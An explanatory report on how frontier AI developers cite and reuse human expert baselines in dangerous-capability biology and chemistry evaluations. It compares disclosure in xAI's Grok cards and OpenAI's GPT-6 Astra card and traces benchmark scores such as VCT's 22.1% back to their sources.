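# Third-Party and Reused Human Baselines in Frontier Model Reports

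## Human baselines that a report borrows

A human baseline is a measured or estimated level of human performance against which people compare an AI model's score. If biologists correctly answer a fifth of the questions on a laboratory test and a model answers half, the baseline is a fifth. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, use baselines to judge how dangerous a new model might be. Often they borrow the baseline from the paper that introduced the test, a contractor, or an earlier model's evaluation. The usual problem with a borrowed baseline is that the reader gets the number but very little of its history.

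### Model reports and the tests in them

A model report, usually called a "model card" or "system card", is the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that leading companies cite the test results in these reports to support important claims about a model's level of risk. It also says the reports are inconsistent in how much detail they give about the tests.

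Some of the tests are dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as by advising on a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Some of these are uplift trials, which compare people who have AI help with a control group that does not. Many others are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items (questions or tasks) with a rule for scoring the answers.

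The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, is a recurring biology benchmark. Its questions ask for help troubleshooting complicated virology protocols, often from text and images together, as Epoch AI explains in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Many depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that laboratory workers pick up at the bench and seldom write down, and SecureBio wanted questions that an internet search would not answer. Even so, the test measures knowledge, which is only part of what causing harm requires. A model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying the centrifuges, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes, so the same model poses very different risks depending on whether its user is a novice, a trained expert or a state programme.

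McCaslin and colleagues use the example of a model scoring 60% on a benchmark to show how little one can learn about real-world risk from a raw score. Benchmarks vary in difficulty, and 60% would be a poor score on an easy one. On the Virology Capabilities Test, however, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas, so 60% would be more than two and a half times the experts' score.

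A developer can instead compare the new model with its own earlier models. This shows progress but not the absolute level of capability, so each model may look only slightly better than the last even as the series passes the point of concern. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro presented its chemical and biological results this way. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, redrew the chart with expert scores added. The model scored above the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The paper notes that one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test than the model took. The redrawn chart therefore overstates the model's performance relative to the experts on that test.

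### How the number enters a safety decision

Developers often want to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They reason that a written test is easier than the real task it represents, so a model that scores below experts on the test can hardly give expert help with the task. Reed and colleagues call performance below the experts a natural threshold for ruling out risk. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* cites Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, as saying that the labs implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify safety.

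An expert baseline can also be a reason for safeguards when a model scores above it. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company put filters for bioweapons requests on all its products after the model beat expert figures in biology, but considered its ordinary refusal policy sufficient for hacking because models remained well below human professionals. Companies may also add safeguards when test results are inconclusive. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out the level of dangerous help that its policy calls ASL-3, and released the model under the safeguards for that level.

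*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues that an AI that fails such a test is probably safe, but that nobody yet knows whether one that passes is dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example with the same asymmetry, in which undergraduate-level novices score 60% on a laboratory test. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks the capability, while a score of 60% or higher is only some evidence that the model has it, and the model needs further testing.

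If the people tested for a baseline were hurried, badly paid or short of tools, their score comes out too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is. If they had advantages that the model lacked, their score comes out too high, the model seems to fall short of the experts, and the developer may leave out needed safeguards.

Ruling out dangerous capabilities has become harder in biology. In early 2023, models mostly scored below the expert baselines on public multiple-choice benchmarks, but Epoch AI finds that models now clearly exceed those baselines on most of these tests. Experts are still the comparison for harder judgements. In 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos 5.1 could not functionally replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. It also rated the risk from automated AI research as low because the model remained well below Anthropic's own researchers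 and engineers. Outsiders have even less to check in such conclusions than in a percentage.

### Where a human number comes from

In the simplest case, a developer tests people specifically for the model it is reporting on, so the baseline is not borrowed. It can give them the same items and tools as the model, and it knows how the sessions were run. The control group of an uplift trial also provides this kind of baseline. The developer may still describe such a baseline badly.

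Testing people again for every release is expensive, so a developer may reuse a human baseline that it collected for an earlier model's evaluation. The test may have changed since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that safety scores from previous cards are generally not directly comparable with the newest ones, because graders, datasets and other details of measurement change. The warning is about models' scores, but the same changes would put a human score out of date.

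A third-party baseline comes from a group other than the developer that cites it, often the one that wrote the benchmark. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark for AI agents, the team recruited biologists who had a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology or cloning, and at least two years of Python programming. They checked résumés, allowed up to five hours per task and paid $200 for each completed task. They banned AI assistance and enforced the ban with screenshots and comparisons with model-written answers.

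Different companies can reuse the same published human baseline. In 2025, xAI cited the 22.1% expert score from the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview compares the model's score of 0.574 with an expert score of 0.221, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a secondhand summary of that report. Neither company had to test virologists itself to make the comparison.

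Contractors also supply numbers, which can be harder to trace because contract work need not be published. Reed and colleagues credit Gryphon Scientific alongside OpenAI for a set of long-form biorisk questions, and Deloitte for a set of bioweapons questions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. These credits identify who helped make the test, but not who recruited the human participants or whether the contractor tested any. Outside partners sometimes take part in the human comparison itself. For example, *CB Threat Models*, another secondhand summary, lists a partnership between Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics to compare models with top human performers at predicting what a biological sequence will do.

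Some human baselines are assumed without testing anyone. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) shows the human baseline at 100% for both a set of office tasks and the household chores that robots attempt, because people routinely do these tasks. Nobody counted how many people finished them, and people do not finish everything. Estimates of human time have a similar weakness. When experts did the financial modelling tasks in the *FrontierFinance* (2026) benchmark, their times differed from the estimates by about 30%.

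### Provenance and fit

Provenance is the record of who produced a baseline, when, with which people, on which questions and under which conditions. This record can be more or less complete. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives 5 points to a benchmark that mentions human performance only in passing, 10 to one that states a figure without explaining how it was obtained, and 15 to one that includes both the figure and the explanation.

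Fit is how closely the conditions of the human test match those of the model test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools. Researchers often fall short of this. Cowley, Natter and colleagues wrote in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) that machine learning lacked any agreed method for testing people in such comparisons. If people and machines get a task in different forms, the gap between their scores may reflect the difference in form and reveal little about ability, a point that *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* takes from the psychologist Chaz Firestone.

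Making a human baseline comparable to model results takes deliberate work. In *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of experiments, models answered questions with and without background knowledge that the researchers had prepared, so the human experts also answered twice, the second time with the same background. Each expert received questions from a matching subfield.

An invented case shows why a reader has to check a baseline's provenance and its fit separately. A developer tests a model on 50 laboratory questions. The model can search the web, has to pick one correct answer to each question, and scores 55%. Two human scores are available for comparison. The first, 40%, comes from a university team that published a complete account of its thirty virologists, their recruitment, their pay and the margin of error. This score is well documented but fits the model's test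 poorly. It covers all 200 questions in the set from which the 50 were taken, and the virologists had no internet access and had to identify every correct answer to each question, which is harder than picking one. The second score, 61%, comes from a contractor who gave eight virologists the same 50 questions as the model, in the same format and with the same web search. This score fits well, but a reader can't tell, because the developer's report says only "expert baseline: 61%".

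The university's 40% baseline is very well documented but is a poor comparison for the model's score. The contractor's 61% is a good comparison, though its origin is almost undocumented. The choice between them changes the decision about safeguards. The model beats the 40% baseline by 15 points, which gives the developer a reason to add safeguards. It falls 6 points short of the 61% baseline, so the developer can argue that the risk is absent, although with only eight people a gap of that size may be chance. Someone who reads only the developer's report and the university's paper can list every flaw in the 40% figure, because the university team wrote the conditions down, but cannot learn that the 61% is the better comparison.

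### Questions to ask of a borrowed number

- Who took the test, and who ran it? The word "expert" covers a lot of ground, and some human baselines do not involve experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the people behind *ABC-Bench* were experienced biologists who could program. A model could pass one group and trail the other on the same items. The number of people matters too, since a handful of them gives a noisy average.
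- When did they take it? The date helps to show which version of the test they saw and whether the number predates the model. It also bears on what help was around. A study from before capable chatbots existed had no need to forbid them, but a recent one without such a rule may have measured people and AI together.
- Which items did they answer? People may have sat the whole benchmark, a random part of it, or only the questions in their own field, as the virologists did for the 22.1%. A model's average over all the items is then an average over different questions.
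- Under which conditions did they work? Time, tools, pay and answer format can all move a human score. One human figure in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, for diagnosing published medical cases, comes from a company's preprint in which general physicians worked without a search engine. Doctors in a clinic can look things up.
- Which statistic is it? The number could be a mean, a median or the best person's score, and a model's best run does not belong beside the average expert. The spread matters as much. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% on that test would be above the experts' average and still inside the range of uncertainty around it.

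## What recent model reports say about their baselines

To check a borrowed baseline, a reader should first record what the model report gives: the human figure, the name and version of the test, the developer's words for the people ("human expert", "PhD scientists") and any source attached to the figure. A citation for the benchmark is weaker evidence of the figure's origin than a citation for the figure itself, because someone other than the benchmark's creators may have supplied the human score. The reader should also record the date of the report version. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and changed it on three later days that month, once to correct health scores that came from a misconfigured test.

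Some developers give the human baseline a table column, some mention it in a sentence about the results, and some convert it into a threshold. In xAI's model cards, the disclosure changed considerably within a year, while many of the tests stayed the same.

### xAI's cards from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6

xAI's August 2025 card for Grok 4 gives both of its human scores in one sentence. It puts human expert performance at 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, which tests the ability to find mistakes in biological laboratory protocols, and at 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The version of Grok 4 for software developers scored 47% on BioLP-Bench and 60% on VCT, and the web version scored 44% and 71%. xAI concluded that both versions had reached "superhuman performance" at spotting problems in protocols and virology experiments.

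xAI gives no source for either human score, though one page earlier it cites the papers that introduced the two benchmarks. It also doesn't report how many experts took the tests, how long they had, what they could look up or how widely their scores varied. Without the spread, "superhuman" is too strong a word, because the better version of the model beat the experts' figure on BioLP-Bench by less than nine points, and some of those experts may well have outscored it.

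In the same card, xAI says third-party testing found Grok 4 less able than a human professional to carry out a whole cyberattack. The company does not name the third party, describe the professional or give a score for either side. Yet it relied on this comparison when it decided that hacking, unlike biology, needed no extra filters.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) puts human scores in their own column, "Human Baseline", for seven tests. The human scores are 61% and 43% on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark on knowledge relevant to weapons, 22% on VCT, and 38% on BioLP-Bench. The other three tests come from LAB-Bench and cover faulty protocols (ProtocolQA, 79%), scientific figures (FigQA, 77%) and genetic cloning (CloningScenarios, 60%). Grok 4.1 scored 37% on BioLP-Bench, one point below the human baseline, although xAI had announced a "superhuman"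 result on that test for its previous model three months earlier.

xAI reports no human baseline for CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, but claims in the text below the table that Grok 4.1 performs substantially below human cybersecurity experts on that benchmark.

xAI also credits five papers for the human scores in this card, but doesn't match them to rows. A reader can guess most of the matches from the titles. The two WMDP scores are harder to match because the five include both the paper that introduced WMDP and a RAND Corporation study of what language models know about biology.

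The Grok 4.1 card also includes a caveat that the human baselines from earlier work probably understate what experts with experience in a question's particular domain could do. This is good practice because it tells readers that the model would probably look less impressive next to a specialist than it does in the table. The same caveat covers all seven scores, but it applies less to the VCT baseline, where virologists answered questions from their own sub-areas, than to a baseline from a general biology test. xAI still filtered requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge, which was the cautious choice.

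xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, keeps the column and the caveat but lacks the sentence that named the five papers. The RAND study has disappeared from the reference list as well. The papers that introduced WMDP, VCT and LAB-Bench remain there only as citations for the tests. The BioLP-Bench row is gone, and the other six human scores are the same as in November. Someone who starts from this card has no pointer to the RAND study, while someone who also opens the previous card finds it in a minute. Reading back through a developer's earlier reports is often the quickest way to recover a lost source.

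Comparing cards also reveals changes that are not visible in a single card. Grok 4 scores 60% on VCT in both 2025 cards but 55% in the Grok 4.20 card, and xAI does not explain the difference. According to the 2025 cards, xAI used only the text questions from VCT, which also has questions with images. The Grok 4.20 card has no such statement. xAI may have added the image questions or changed something else about the test, but it still lists the human score as 22%. The commentary under the table repeats the November wording almost unchanged, including a remark about CloningScenarios that the new scores contradict.

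Three months later, xAI no longer reported human scores. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July under the company's new trading name, SpaceXAI, gives the model's scores as 65.5% on VCT and 90.9% on the biology part of WMDP, with no comparison scores. xAI calls this level of knowledge "solid but sub-threshold". In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) added scores for the previous model, but still none for humans. The VCT score rose slightly to 67.4%, and the WMDP biology score fell slightly to 90.0%. xAI again concludes that the model is below its safety thresholds. The card refers readers to xAI's framework document for the definition of those thresholds and does not give their values.

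xAI described a model with 60% on VCT as superhuman in August 2025, and a year later described one with 67.4% as below the threshold. Both statements could be true, because a company may set its threshold well above the average expert's score if it thinks a written test captures only part of what a dangerous project requires. But the Grok 4.6 card gives neither the experts' score nor the threshold, so readers cannot tell how far the model is from either. xAI also infers that the model would give an already trained person only limited practical help, but it bases this claim about people on tests for which the card reports no human scores.

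A reader can fill in some of the missing numbers from the older cards. The 22% for VCT is still the published expert average, but the reader would first need to check the format of the model's test. The old 79% for ProtocolQA doesn't apply, because it comes from a multiple-choice test and xAI now uses open-ended questions. The new card reports a single LAB-Bench average over protocol, sequence and cloning questions, so the older cards' separate human scores aren't comparable either.

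xAI is more careful about where the scores of competing models come from. In the Grok 4.6 card xAI names the outside organisation that ran most of the coding and engineering tests, and for CyberGym, a benchmark on exploiting known software flaws, it cites rival companies' own system cards. The same habit would have been enough for the human scores.

### An audit of three reports from 2025

The most systematic check on this kind of disclosure is the audit that Reed and colleagues published in October 2025. They used STREAM to rate every chemical and biological benchmark in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risk and whose reports had enough detail to rate, so these were some of the better reports of the time.

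STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives to each other, so the audit counts 23. A benchmark earned a partial pass on a criterion if it had all the minimum elements listed in the rubric, and a full pass if it also had all or most of a longer list. For most benchmarks, two of the three authors rated the criteria separately, with written reasons, and then all three met to settle differences, occasionally by vote. The Gemini report had only one initial rater. Before finishing, the three authors sent their ratings to the companies' safety teams for objections.

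Under STREAM, a developer that uses human scores should describe the participants and how testers recruited them, give statistics for their performance, note how their test differed from the model's, and explain how testers elicited that performance. A developer that doesn't use human scores should explain why they were inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison. xAI's last two cards omit human scores without explaining why.

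Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and eight were fully met. Individual benchmarks met far fewer. Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best result for any benchmark was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. The same developer can document one test well and another badly, so readers have to assess each benchmark separately.

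All three audited reports included some version of VCT. The o3 and Opus 4 reports gave the human score but no labelled confidence intervals for the models' results, while the Gemini report gave the intervals but no human score. Readers need both to judge whether a model's lead over the virologists was larger than the noise, and none of the reports provided both.

Google DeepMind also left out human scores for its other chemical and biological benchmarks, though they were easy to find. Reed and colleagues took all the expert scores for their redrawn chart from three papers published before the Gemini report. They consider this kind of omission easy to fix, since a developer only needs to summarise a few details from the benchmark's original paper.

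Seven of the criteria went unmet in every report, including those on example questions and on a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of the model. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may hold back such details because they could help an attacker or have commercial value. Neither reason seems to justify leaving out the number of virologists in a study or the hours they had.

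The audit covers only chemical and biological benchmarks in three reports from one season, and it leaves out uplift trials. The ratings involve judgement, and all three authors helped write STREAM, the standard they applied. They say that reasonable people could disagree with some of the ratings. Their overall impression was that model reports were becoming more detailed over time, but xAI's cards became less detailed about human scores between November 2025 and July 2026.

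### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes its human baselines more fully than any of xAI's cards do. OpenAI uses four biology tests to judge whether the model has reached "High" capability, the level at which it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. The company takes each test's indicative threshold, a score that counts as a warning sign, from human experts.

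For VCT, OpenAI credits a SecureBio preprint and reports that SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts, that their mean score was 22.1%, and that the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds the last figure to 31% and uses it as an estimate of the 80th percentile. It also states the number of questions (322) and the format, in which the test taker must select every true statement and no false ones. This is a good way to cite a third-party baseline because readers can see who produced the number, how many people took part and what OpenAI did with it. The card still omits how much time the experts had, which tools they could use and any margin of error around their scores.

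OpenAI ran two of the other human tests itself. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, and their 80th percentile score was 54%. Twelve independent experts with doctorates took TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about errors in unpublished protocols, and their 80th percentile score was 36.4%. OpenAI does not say when it tested either group. With only twelve people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so one unusually good or bad participant could shift the threshold noticeably.

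On VCT, xAI compared Grok 4 with the experts' average, while OpenAI's card for Astra uses their 80th percentile, which is harder to beat. A model that scored 25% on VCT would beat the average virologist but still fall below OpenAI's threshold. ProtocolQA is the only one of the four tests on which Astra scored below the threshold, with 41.36% against 54%. The card doesn't give an average for the nineteen scientists, so a reader can't tell whether Astra is also below the typical expert or only below the best ones.

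The fourth test, on tacit knowledge, has the least documented baseline. OpenAI built the 60 multiple-choice questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and uses a "consensus expert baseline" of 80%, which it explains as treating the most common expert answer to each question as correct. This could mean that the experts' most common answers matched the answer key 80% of the time, or that those answers served as the key and individual experts agreed with them 80% of the time. These are different quantities, and a group's majority vote usually does better than its members do individually. The card does not include the number of experts or a description of them.

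On this test, the comparison with people also depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra declined many of the questions because of its safety training. Its raw score was 63.33%, below the experts' 80%, but it rises to 90% when OpenAI counts every refusal as correct to get a cautious upper bound. OpenAI reports both scores, so readers can see that the conclusion depends on the adjustment. SecureBio ran its own tests for the same card and excluded refused questions instead. As a result, the card contains three VCT scores for Astra (55.78%, 63.11% and 57.8%), although SecureBio also used an earlier version of the model. All three are well above the human score of 31%, so the choice doesn't change that comparison, but it is still useful to record which score was compared with the human one.

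Some of OpenAI's other thresholds draw on experts' opinions but not their performance. To test whether Astra could help specialists design something new and dangerous, the company asked the model to predict, for example, how mutations change a protein or which coronaviruses can enter which cells. For three of these tests, it set the threshold partly through internal discussion and a survey asking 14 outside experts where the threshold should be. Nothing in the card indicates that any of them attempted the task, though a reader skimming for human numbers could easily mistake "14 external experts" for the size of a baseline group. OpenAI acknowledges that choosing these thresholds is difficult.

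Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview uses the same virologists' score. The secondhand summary that quotes the score may have left out its accompanying description, so the report itself is a better source for what Anthropic disclosed about the experts.

### Cyber and AI research

Human scores are much rarer outside biology. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest it has given any model, and supports this with benchmark results that compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines Critical capability as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, so a measured human baseline matters less to that judgment than it would to a claim that a model is weaker than professionals.

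xAI tested Grok 4.6 on an internal AI research benchmark of tasks from its engineers' daily work, such as finding faults in large training runs. The model scored 61.1%, ahead of four competing models and two older Grok models. The model card has no score for the engineers.

Some results use human time as the unit of measurement. For the Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated how hard a mathematics problem the model can solve without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The minutes refer to how long people need to solve the problems, but OpenAI does not say in its account of the result whose time this is or how it was measured.

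### The baselines side by side

The table covers the human scores on biology and chemistry tests in xAI's cards and in OpenAI's card for Astra.

| Report | Human baseline | Source named for the baseline | Participants | Time or tools | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4, August 2025 | 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, 22.1% on VCT | None; papers cited for the benchmarks only | "Human expert" | Not stated | Not stated |
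| xAI, Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Seven scores, from 22% to 79% | Five papers, not matched to scores | "Human expert" | Not stated | Caveat that specialists might do better |
| xAI, Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Six scores, from 22% to 79% | "Previous work" | Not stated | Not stated | Same caveat |
| xAI, Grok 4.5, July 2026 | None | – | – | – | – |
| xAI, Grok 4.6, August 2026 | None | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, VCT | Mean 22.1%; threshold 31% | SecureBio preprint | 36 virology experts | Not stated | 78th percentile, no margin of error |
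| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, ProtocolQA | 80th percentile 54% | OpenAI's own test | 19 scientists with doctorates and over a year in the laboratory | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, tacit knowledge | Consensus 80% | None; questions made with Gryphon Scientific | "Expert" | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile 36.4% | OpenAI's own test | 12 independent experts with doctorates | Not stated | Not stated |

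The reports don't give the time people had or the tools they could use for any of these baselines, even where OpenAI ran the test itself and must have known both. A few words would be enough to add, for example, that the virologists who averaged 22.1% could search the internet. That makes their low score more informative, but neither xAI nor OpenAI mentions it.

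## Tracing a biology baseline to the study behind it

A model report may give only a percentage score for the human baseline, but whoever tested those people probably wrote a fuller account. A reader can look for that account in four steps, none of which requires understanding the test's questions.

1. Follow the citation. If the developer attaches a source to the human score, start there. Otherwise try the paper that introduced the benchmark, the developer's earlier reports, and other papers that compare models with people on the same test.
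2. Find the table, chart or sentence that holds the number. Search for "human", "expert" and "baseline" as well as for the figure, because 0.61 in a model report may be 60.8% in the original. Check the appendices too. If the number isn't there, the document is not its source, even if it is the only one the developer cites.
3. Identify the people and the items they answered, along with the time and tools they had.
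4. Write down what is still missing, and how sure each link is. A figure is confirmed if the people who ran the test published it. If a reader matched it to a study by ruling out the alternatives, it is only probable.

The search ends at a document whose authors tested people themselves. If they took the number from someone else, it continues.

### BioLP-Bench: 38.4%

In its Grok 4 card, xAI cites only one paper for BioLP-Bench, a 2024 preprint on the biology server bioRxiv that introduced the benchmark. LLM Stats' directory page, *BioLP-Bench*, links to the same preprint. Such directories are useful for finding a paper but are not evidence for a human score.

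Igor Ivanov, who created BioLP-Bench, complained in a forum discussion that his test and LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA gave inconsistent results, although both are about faults in laboratory protocols. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7.1% on BioLP-Bench, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%. Another participant replied that BioLP-Bench might simply be twice as hard, since humans scored 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-Bench. OpenAI's o1-preview showed nearly the same drop, from 81% to 36%.

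Ivanov answered that he wasn't sure the two groups were comparable. He wrote that he had used graduate students for lack of money, while the LAB-Bench team had used doctoral-level scientists. The drop from 79% to 38% may therefore reflect a harder test, less experienced people, or both.

The forum comment is informal, but it comes from the person responsible for the test, so it is better evidence about the participants than xAI's label, "human expert". It also makes xAI's claim of "superhuman performance" harder to defend. Experienced scientists would probably have scored above 38.4%, though this isn't certain, because graduate students often spend more time at the bench than their supervisors do and the test is about practical mistakes.

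The number of students, the time they had, the tools they could use and the number of protocols each one checked remain unconfirmed, as neither Ivanov's comment nor xAI's card covers them. The total number of answers matters because Grok 4's lead was small, with its two versions scoring 47% and 44% against the students' 38.4%. If the students gave 100 answers in total, the 95% margin of error around their score would be about 9.5 points, and both versions would fall inside it. With 400 answers, the margin would be about 4.8 points, and both would fall outside. These margins assume that every answer is independent. When a few people each give many answers, the true margin is usually wider.

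### WMDP: 61% in biology and 43% in chemistry

The only WMDP reference in xAI's Grok 4.20 card is the paper that introduced the benchmark, so the trace starts there.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains no human scores. It describes a set of 4,157 questions with four answer choices each, including 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. Someone skimming the paper could think that experts took the test, because experts wrote the questions and at least two from different organisations checked each one. But all the scores belong to models. The strongest model, GPT-4, scored 81.6% in biology and 59.7% in chemistry. The only other point of comparison is random guessing, at 25%.

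xAI's reference therefore supports the test but not the human scores. Of the five papers that xAI credited for its human scores in the earlier Grok 4.1 card, the RAND Corporation study is then the only plausible source left.

The chart that Reed and colleagues redrew for Gemini 2.5 Pro supports the same conclusion. It covers VCT, three parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. They credited the expert scores to the papers that introduced VCT and LAB-Bench and to a February 2025 RAND working paper by Sunishchal Dev and colleagues, *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*. Of the three, only the RAND paper can account for the WMDP scores.

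The working paper is easy to find because RAND's *Grant Ellison*, a list of one co-author's publications, includes it. It is very probably the source of the 61%. The evidence that it is also the source of the 43% is slightly weaker, because its title is about biology and the score is for chemistry. But Reed and colleagues also needed a chemistry score for their chart, and they credit no other paper that could have supplied it.

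It is unconfirmed whether the RAND paper contains these exact figures, how many people they are based on, and what qualifications, time and tools those people had. RAND may have tested the people itself or taken the scores from an earlier study, which would then also have to be found.

Some of these details could considerably change what the scores mean. At one minute per question, the 1,520 biology questions would take a person more than 25 hours, so the participants probably answered only a sample. The questions also cover six subject areas, and a specialist in one may know little about the others. Internet access would have helped a lot, because Li and colleagues drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers. People working from memory would be at a disadvantage against a model probably trained on those papers.

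AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives a figure close to the 61%. It puts the WMDP baseline "set by human experts" at 60% and OpenAI's o1 at around 87%. The one-point difference may be rounding, or the two figures may come from different tests of people. A reader shouldn't count the 60% as separate support for the 61% until the source of both is clear.

### VCT: 22.1%

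The VCT score has the best-documented origin of the three. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the test in 2025. According to a forum post about the release, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, the virologists scored 22.1% with internet access, on questions limited to their own sub-areas.

Two other published figures are consistent with the count of 36 virologists in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, and 34 out of 36 is 94.4%. OpenAI also places a score of 30.8% at the 78th percentile, and 28 out of 36 is 77.8%. Groups of 18 or 50 would fit equally well, so this rough check doesn't prove the count, but it does rule out some others, such as 20 or 40.

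The o3 model scored 43.8% on the benchmark, about twice the experts' 22.1%. But each virologist answered only questions in their specialty, which may have been harder or easier than average. The 94% figure avoids this problem because it compares o3 with each virologist on the questions in that virologist's specialty.

In a hypothetical example, one virologist scores 40% on easy questions and another scores 5% on hard ones, while a model scores 35% on the easy set and 15% on the hard set. Averaged over the two sets, the model scores 25% and the virologists score 22.5%, so the model seems slightly ahead, even though it loses to the first virologist and beats only the second. xAI compared only averages when it put Grok 4's 60% beside the experts' 22.1%. The lead is so large that uneven difficulty can hardly explain all of it, but the size of the lead over each specialist is unknown.

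It is unconfirmed how SecureBio recruited the virologists, how long they worked and how many questions each answered. The benchmark has 322 questions, so the 36 virologists would have answered about nine each if no two answered the same question. If several people answered each question, the average score would be less noisy.

### LAB-Bench: 79%, 77% and 60%

The remaining human scores in the Grok 4.20 card are for three parts of LAB-Bench: ProtocolQA (79%), FigQA (77%) and CloningScenarios (60%). The source to check is the benchmark's own paper, by Jon Laurent and colleagues. Reed and colleagues credit it for human scores, and the 79% matches the ProtocolQA figure in the forum discussion with Ivanov. The only description of the participants given with these figures is Ivanov's comment that the LAB-Bench team used doctoral-level scientists. The group's size and the test conditions are unconfirmed.

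The three scores do not deserve equal trust. FutureHouse, the laboratory that built LAB-Bench, reported in its announcement that the cloning questions were so laborious that its human evaluators often didn't think them worth the time. It warned that the human baseline might be "unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists" and suggested that human baselines might stop being meaningful for harder tasks.

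A score is hard to interpret when people skip questions. If an evaluator gets ten cloning questions, attempts six and answers five correctly, the score is 83% of the questions attempted but only 50% of the whole set. It is unconfirmed which method produced the 60% human baseline, and people may have rushed the questions they did attempt. Grok 4.20 scored 67% on CloningScenarios, but the laboratory that published the baseline thinks it may be too low, so a seven-point lead is poor evidence that the model outperforms trained molecular biologists.

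The human and model scores may also cover different questions. FutureHouse released 80% of LAB-Bench and kept 20% private so that it could later check whether models had trained on the public questions. Outside developers can normally test only on the public part, while the human scores may cover the whole benchmark. If FutureHouse chose the private questions at random, this should make little difference.

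xAI lists the 60% for CloningScenarios in the same column as the 79%, without mentioning any of these doubts. Its caveat that human baselines probably underestimate specialists is right about the direction of the error, but it doesn't say that this applies most to CloningScenarios.

### How the scores travel

Human scores also reach model reports and policy arguments through research papers. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. He ran each model ten times on each of eight benchmarks, including the text-only questions from VCT, parts of LAB-Bench and the biology part of WMDP. He reports that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the VCT questions, and that several models matched or exceeded experts on CloningScenarios and the WMDP biology questions.

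Justen measured the models' scores himself and found that asking a model to reason step by step made little difference to them. In a forum summary of the study, also called *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, he describes the human scores as "the reported expert baselines", which means that he took them from earlier work.

The source of each of Justen's baselines is unconfirmed. He co-wrote *The WMDP Benchmark*, but that paper has no human scores, so his expert baseline for WMDP must come from somewhere else. For VCT, the virologists' 22.1% is an average for the whole test, which includes questions with images, but Justen used only the text questions. He also co-wrote the VCT paper, so he may have had a separate human score for the text questions. If he used the 22.1%, the experts and the models answered partly different questions.

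The human scores matter even more in one of his charts, where Justen rescales each model's result with the formula

(model accuracy − expert accuracy) / (1 − expert accuracy)

The result is the fraction of the gap between the experts and a perfect score that the model closes. A model that matches the experts gets 0, a perfect model gets 1, and a model below the experts gets a negative number. With o3 at 43.8% and the virologists at 22.1%, the result is 0.217 divided by 0.779, or about 0.28.

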